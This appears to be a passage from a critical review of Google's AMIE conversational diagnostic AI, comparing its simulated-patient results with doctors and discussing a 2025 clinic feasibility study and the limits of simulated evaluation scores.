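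Each actor had two text conversations about the same illness, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors from Canada and India. The order was random, the actors did not know which was which, and each conversation lasted at most 20 minutes. Afterwards AMIE and the doctor each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests and treatment. The actors rated the conversations. Specialists in the relevant field, who knew the correct diagnosis, rated the conversations and the recommendations.

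Most of the rating criteria come from instruments already used to assess doctors, including a GMC questionnaire for patients and the mark sheets of PACES, a practical examination for physicians in the UK. The criteria cover history-taking, explanation, empathy, diagnosis and management.

| | Preprint (2024) | *Nature* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialists rating each scenario | 1 | 3 |
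| Specialists' criteria on which AMIE did significantly better | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Actors' criteria on which AMIE did significantly better | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

AMIE also named the right disease more often than the doctors, whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis or up to the first ten. The doctors listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage when up to ten counted, but not when only the first did.

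When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the doctors' transcripts, it diagnosed about as well as from its own and better than the doctors had, so its advantage in diagnosis did not come from better questions. Their test with shortened transcripts supported the same conclusion. Yet the specialists rated AMIE's history-taking significantly higher than the doctors'. Even experienced human examiners can evidently prefer one history to another when the two are about equally useful for diagnosis, at least to AMIE.

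The number of criteria also makes the result look more decisive than it is. AMIE wrote much longer replies than the doctors, and Tu and colleagues suggest that these may have seemed to take more effort. A good general impression can raise the marks for empathy, clarity and structure together, so the 30 criteria are far from independent. The specialists may also have recognised AMIE's transcript by its style.

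The text-chat format put the doctors at a disadvantage. They had two practice sessions with the chat program, but doctors rarely interview patients by live text chat. They normally hear a patient's voice, often see the patient, and can examine someone who comes to the clinic. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't represent usual practice, even in telemedicine.

Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, but only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly to have no worrying new diagnosis. Actors may also describe symptoms more clearly than real patients do. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had limited English.

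The AMIE study used 159 scenarios, far more than an ordinary OSCE, although each doctor saw only about eight. The full set is enough to compare AMIE with the doctors as a group, but eight cases per doctor are too few to rank them individually.

Google has since extended the system and tested the new versions in further simulations. One version interpreted skin photographs, heart tracings and documents in 105 scenarios, and specialists rated it above primary care doctors on 29 of 32 general criteria. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that manages treatment over several visits. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduces one that holds consultations by video.

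### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of AMIE in a clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston hospital's primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. The patient's doctor then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians used the medical records to decide each patient's actual diagnosis.

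For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first diagnosis was right or very close in 56% of cases. The correct diagnosis was among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list of possible diagnoses in 90%.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of a doctor who could have read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the doctor, it also influenced the diagnosis AMIE was scored against. Accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though the difference could be due to chance.

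Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which:

| | Doctor better | Equal | AMIE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Treatment plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

AMIE no longer had the clear lead it had in the simulations, and the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The comparison favoured the doctors this time, because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript. The researchers also shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each case to match the shorter one, and the longer list was usually AMIE's.

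The blinding was only partly successful. The physicians guessed which plan was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues treat the 59% figure as reassuring, but its denominator includes the cases in which the physicians made no guess.

None of the supervising physicians had to stop a chat, but with 100 chats, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. By the researchers' first account, supervisors stepped in with a correction or addition in three cases. The study later appeared in *The Lancet*, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the number of such cases as up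 to six.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study's design does not fully support that title, because it had no comparison group of similar patients who saw their doctor without using AMIE first. However, doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared.

### What the clinic adds about process scores

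The physicians who reviewed the chats gave AMIE very high marks for history-taking, including the top mark for past medical history in 83 of 98 cases. During the first half of the study, AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. The same model averaged only 2.6 out of 10 for history in ClinDEF. The scales and examiners differ, but AMIE's instructions include a separate phase for taking a history, while ClinDEF's prompt doesn't require a full one. This supports the view that ClinDEF's low history marks mostly reflect its instructions.

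The reviewers judged that leaving out the family history was acceptable in 43 of the 98 cases. A benchmark that deducts marks for this omission with every patient would still have marked AMIE down in those cases.

Brodeur and colleagues also logged AMIE's list of diagnoses and its stated probabilities after every turn. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell by similar amounts whether or not AMIE ranked the right disease first at the end. A fall in a model's entropy is therefore poor evidence that its questions are leading it to the right diagnosis.

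In the chats that ended well, the list was better from the first turn and kept improving, while in the others it hardly improved. Brodeur and colleagues suspect premature closure. But they grouped the chats by outcome, so some difference was inevitable, and some patients may have had illnesses that could not be identified without an examination or a test.

### Whether simulated scores predict clinical performance

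Some of AMIE's results in simulation carried over to the clinic. Physicians rated its conversations highly, and higher than in the first simulation, though the clinic used a newer model. Real patients rated AMIE lower than the actors had, and fewer than half thought that it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no private medical history to protect, which may explain why the simulation overestimated trust. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower patient ratings may reflect a basic limitation of simulated settings.

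Finding out whether simulated scores predict clinical ones would require several AI systems with different simulated scores, all tested with real patients. Researchers have made this comparison for students in medicine and other health professions. OSCE scores explained between 1.4% and 39.7% of the variation in the students' clinical performance, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.63.
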